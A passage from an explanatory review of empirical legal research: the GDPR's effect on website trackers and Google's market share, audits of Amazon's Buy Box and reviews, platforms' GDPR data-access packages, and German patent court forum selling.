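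Rare events are a further difficulty. The benchmark leaves out many examples of the most common answer so that a model can't score well by always giving it, but a researcher has to work with all the cases. If 20 of 1,000 opinions overrule a precedent, a model that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of opinion finds 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 98 others. Only about one in six flagged opinions then overrules a precedent. A scholar counting overruled precedents would still have to read all 116 flagged opinions, though that is much less work than reading all 1,000.

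## Observation of websites, platforms and courts

### What websites did when the GDPR took effect

The GDPR took effect throughout the European Union on May 25, 2018, so researchers could not apply it to some websites and not others. They had to observe what websites did before and after that date. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and the management scholars Michail Batikas and Tobias Kretschmer (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, covering the twelve months before the law took effect and the six months after.

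They counted connections to outside technology providers. When someone opens a news site, the page usually fetches material from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement, a video player or a script that counts visitors. Each connection lets the outside company collect data about the visitor. Some of these companies store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. The average site in the sample contacted 15.6 outside domains, of which 6.7 set cookies.

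The GDPR applies only to websites based in the EU, wherever their visitors are, and to websites based elsewhere that target people in the EU. Peukert and colleagues sorted the sites by their owners' location and by their audience, which they inferred from domain endings, languages and traffic.

| Based in | Audience in | Share of sites | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those setting cookies |
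| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | EU | 19% | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | 7% | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | 12% | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 62% | −2.2% | −3.1% |

These figures measure a sudden drop in May 2018. The number of outside connections had been growing for years, so comparing simple averages from before and after the law would mix its effect with that growth. The researchers compared each website with itself, fitted one trend line to the months before the law and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the two lines in May 2018. For sites the law doesn't cover, the simple average rose from 15.3 to 15.7 connections. The 2.2% drop amounts to about a third of one connection per site.

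The drop also didn't last. Connections soon started growing again in all four groups, and by November 2018 the sites outside the GDPR had far more connections than just before it took effect. The number of cookies stayed lower on the sites the law covers but returned to its old level on the others. After October it fell on all sites, at about the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked tracking cookies, so the last weeks of data are of little use for judging the GDPR's effect.

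The drop on sites the law didn't cover is the paper's evidence for the Brussels effect. Site owners may follow a law that doesn't bind them because they want to avoid the cost of a second version, hope to win European customers later, or expect similar laws at home. Many also couldn't be sure in 2018 whether the law covered them. The providers may have caused part of the drop. If a provider's script stopped connecting to other companies, every site that used the script would show fewer connections, even if its owner had done nothing. That would still be a spillover of European law, but through the providers rather than the site owners.

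This evidence is real but modest. Frankenreiter's separate study of privacy policies found no sign of a Brussels effect. Peukert and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because writing a second privacy policy costs less than running a second website. This explanation fits the argument about costs in Bechtold's later work on AI regulation.

### Google's larger share of a smaller market

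Google also lost connections, about 2.4% across all its services, but its competitors lost more in the two markets that depend most on personal data, analytics and advertising. In analytics, the services that measure a site's visitors, connections to Google fell by about 1.7% and those to the average competitor by 2.6%. Google's market share rose by 1.4 percentage points from 39.4% in analytics and by 0.4 points from 27.1% in advertising. In video and audio players, its share fell by 1.1 points from 75.8%. Its share across all services rose by about 0.3 points from 29.7%.

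"Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance: Evidence from the GDPR" explains its findings by arguing that the GDPR makes it riskier to share data between companies than to use it within one. A website can be jointly liable for what its providers do with visitors' data, and fines go up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A website owner may therefore prefer a big provider that can afford lawyers and can collect one consent for many services. This is plausible, but the data don't directly show why owners kept or dropped a provider.

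The gains are small and less certain than the statistics make them look. Google is a single company, and its standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, are practically zero. They do not measure how much its share would have drifted without the law. In a more informative test of the whole market, an index of concentration rose by 1.7% after the GDPR, but it did not change significantly when the researchers excluded Google.

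Peukert and colleagues avoid strong causal claims about the GDPR because they had no clear comparison group, but they tested the obvious alternative explanations. Connections to Facebook fell in most groups after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal broke in March 2018, but they fell much more in May. Piracy sites, which tend to ignore the law, showed no significant change. All 96 versions of the statistical model showed a decrease. It is reasonable to conclude that the GDPR caused most of the sudden drop, but the evidence is much weaker for the later months and for Google's position in the long run.

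Bechtold also co-wrote a 2022 study in which researchers signed up at websites and checked whether the sites had valid consent for the marketing emails they sent. This came closer to showing whether a particular site obeys the law, which a falling number of connections doesn't show.

### Auditing Amazon

An algorithmic audit tests an automated system from outside, by systematically querying it or collecting its outputs. Researchers can save a site's results repeatedly, have programs pose as users, or recruit real people as testers. Reading the code would be more direct, but companies usually keep it secret. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) summarizes audits that several of its seven authors had carried out and discusses how regulators could use such methods. The seven include Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Gummadi.

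The audits concern self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products or business partners over their competitors. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells goods on it, and sells storage and delivery services to the merchants it competes with.

When several merchants offer the same product, Amazon's algorithm picks one of them for the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. More than 80% of Amazon's sales go through it. The researchers searched for 100 popular terms in India, the United States, Germany and France and recorded over 70,000 contests for the Buy Box in two weeks. Amazon won more than 80% of those it entered. In India, where Amazon may not sell directly, the researchers treated merchants that it part-owned as Amazon. In the United States and India, a competitor offered a lower price in 25% of the contests that Amazon won. In Germany and France, the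 figure was 12% to 14%.

To test whether customers simply prefer to buy from Amazon, the researchers surveyed 50 people in each country about 15 products, which gave 3,000 choices. Participants saw the four cheapest offers for each product, with the sellers' names, ratings and delivery options, and picked one.

| Country | Participants who chose Amazon's offer | Buy Box wins by Amazon for the same products |
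| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 54% | 90% |
| United States | 21% | 92% |
| Germany | 20% | 74% |
| France | 28% | 83% |
| All four | 31% | Over 80% |

The gap is large enough to raise suspicion, but it doesn't prove self-preferencing. The researchers only used products from contests that Amazon had won without offering the lowest price. This excludes three quarters of Amazon's wins in the United States, and people would presumably have chosen Amazon more often in those contests because it was also the cheapest.

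The two columns also measure different things. The Buy Box has room for only one seller. If 31% of people prefer Amazon and 23% prefer each of the other three sellers, an algorithm that always picks the most popular offer will pick Amazon every time. This can't fully explain the difference between the columns, because Amazon got less than the 25% that an even split would have given it in the United States and Germany. Another offer must therefore have been more popular for at least some products.

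More fundamentally, nobody knows what a neutral Amazon page would look like. In another survey, in India, 54% of participants chose Amazon's affiliated merchants when the page showed how many ratings each seller had received, compared with 15% when the researchers hid that number. The number of ratings helps buyers who want an experienced seller, and it also favours big sellers, including Amazon's partners. Because buyers' preferences depend partly on the page, researchers can't use either version to determine what buyers really want.

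To my mind the paper's best evidence of unequal treatment is about customer reviews.

Amazon may strike out a customer's complaint about a late parcel if Amazon handled the delivery, and the complaint then no longer counts towards the seller's rating. It does not do this for merchants who use another carrier. A study of 4 million reviews of 4,000 sellers found that Amazon had struck out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers who used its full storage and delivery service. Not blaming sellers for Amazon's mistakes is fair, but it means that their ratings are no longer comparable with those of other sellers. In an experiment, the share of participants who chose these sellers fell from 81% to 65% when the ratings included the struck-out reviews.

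The audit of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is harder to interpret. In 73% of 1,000 choices, participants preferred the top result on Amazon's website to the product Alexa had put in the shopping cart. That could be self-preferencing or just poor selection, depending on who sold the products.

Dash and colleagues don't say whether Amazon broke the law. Under ordinary competition law, an authority would have to weigh the harm from self-preferencing against its benefits. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from other sellers, whatever the benefits. The authority must still show that the treatment was more favourable, which requires some idea of what equal treatment would have been.

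### What platforms return when users ask for their data

The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Platforms usually answer such requests with a package of downloadable files. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash et al., 2025) audited the packages from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its nine authors include Bechtold and Gummadi. The security conference IEEE S&P accepted the paper for 2026.

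A user can't easily tell whether a data package is complete, because only the platform has the full record. To check, the researchers set up automated test accounts and logged all traffic between the browser and the platform. In each session, a program moved the mouse, played 20 to 25 short videos for 15 to 60 seconds each, and liked some of them at random. After nearly thirty sessions on each platform between October and December 2024, the researchers could compare their log with the data the platform returned.

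TikTok returned everything in the log, and YouTube returned 99.5% of the viewing history. Instagram returned all activity from its home feed but left out videos watched in the separate Reels feed, even though it listed the account's likes for those videos. Repeated requests also produced different results. In one comparison, 12% of the entries in an earlier YouTube package were missing from a later one. Most were advertisements, and the rest were videos that had since disappeared from the platform.

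TikTok's data packages looked less reliable once the researchers collected them from real users in eight countries. Among 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, sometimes within the same country. Instagram provided one or two weeks of history, and YouTube provided all of it. Although a single test account can reveal that a platform left out data, it can't show that the platform treats all users alike.

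The researchers knew what the accounts had done, so they could tell that a video was missing from a package without making a causal claim. But the method can't uncover data that a platform collects or infers without returning it, because the log contains only what passed through the browser. The packages also left out why the platforms collect the data, how long they keep it and who else receives it. The GDPR requires companies to tell users all of this, although Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may appear on the platforms' policy pages.

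The law also requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and in plain language. The researchers asked 400 people, 100 each in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, what these words meant to them. Participants took "concise" to mean that a platform should summarize the data and put the important parts first, and "transparent" to mean that it should disclose everything. A list of every video someone has watched in five years would be transparent in this sense but not concise. The guidance from Europe's data protection authorities contains the same tension.

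Karnam and colleagues conclude that no single presentation can meet all the requirements, which may be too strong. When participants compared the three complete packages, Instagram's came first for both conciseness (43%) and transparency (46%). But different halves of the sample judged the two qualities, so no participant had to weigh one against the other. The researchers' own redesign, tested on another 200 people, beat the best existing version on transparency in 11 of 13 data categories but on conciseness in only 7. Their solution is a browser extension that shows a summary first and lets users open the full data. This seems sensible because the same package can then serve people who want a quick overview and people who want every entry.

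### German patent courts and Google's advertising keywords

In *Forum Selling Abroad*, Bechtold, Frankenreiter and Klerman (2019) asked whether German courts try to attract plaintiffs. A patent owner can usually sue in any of twelve regional courts, yet Düsseldorf, Mannheim and Munich hear 80% to 90% of the cases. This shows that plaintiffs choose strategically, but not that judges try to attract them, so the authors interviewed 50 judges, court officials and lawyers, including some who worked on press and antitrust law. They learned, for example, that Munich's judges had invited about 200 people to a school gymnasium to promote faster proceedings. The judges promised to appoint fewer expert witnesses and to wait less often for a separate ruling on the patent's validity. Faster proceedings are welcome, but if a court doesn't wait for that ruling, a company may have to stop selling a product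 because of a patent that later turns out to be invalid. The interviews are good evidence of what judges were trying to do, but they can't show how many cases the changes attracted. The authors also found interviewees through personal contacts, so the people they spoke to may not be typical.

The study of Google's trademark policy is better designed to support a causal claim. After a European court ruling, Google began in September 2010 to let advertisers in continental Europe use other companies' trademarks as keywords, so that a search for one brand could bring up an advertisement for another. *Trademarks, Triggers, and Online Search* (Bechtold and Tucker, 2014) compared 5.38 million website visits before and after the change and found little difference on average. People looking for the brand's own site became less likely to reach it, while people with a broader interest became more likely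 to. Because a court ruling prompted the change, its timing had nothing to do with what users were searching for. A causal reading is therefore plausible as long as nothing else altered their searches at the same time, but it wouldn't by itself show that the change harmed anyone. In notes on a 2013 talk about the study, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet asked how one can know that people who ended up elsewhere weren't just exploring alternatives, given that the brand's own site usually comes first in the ordinary results (Tushnet, 2013).
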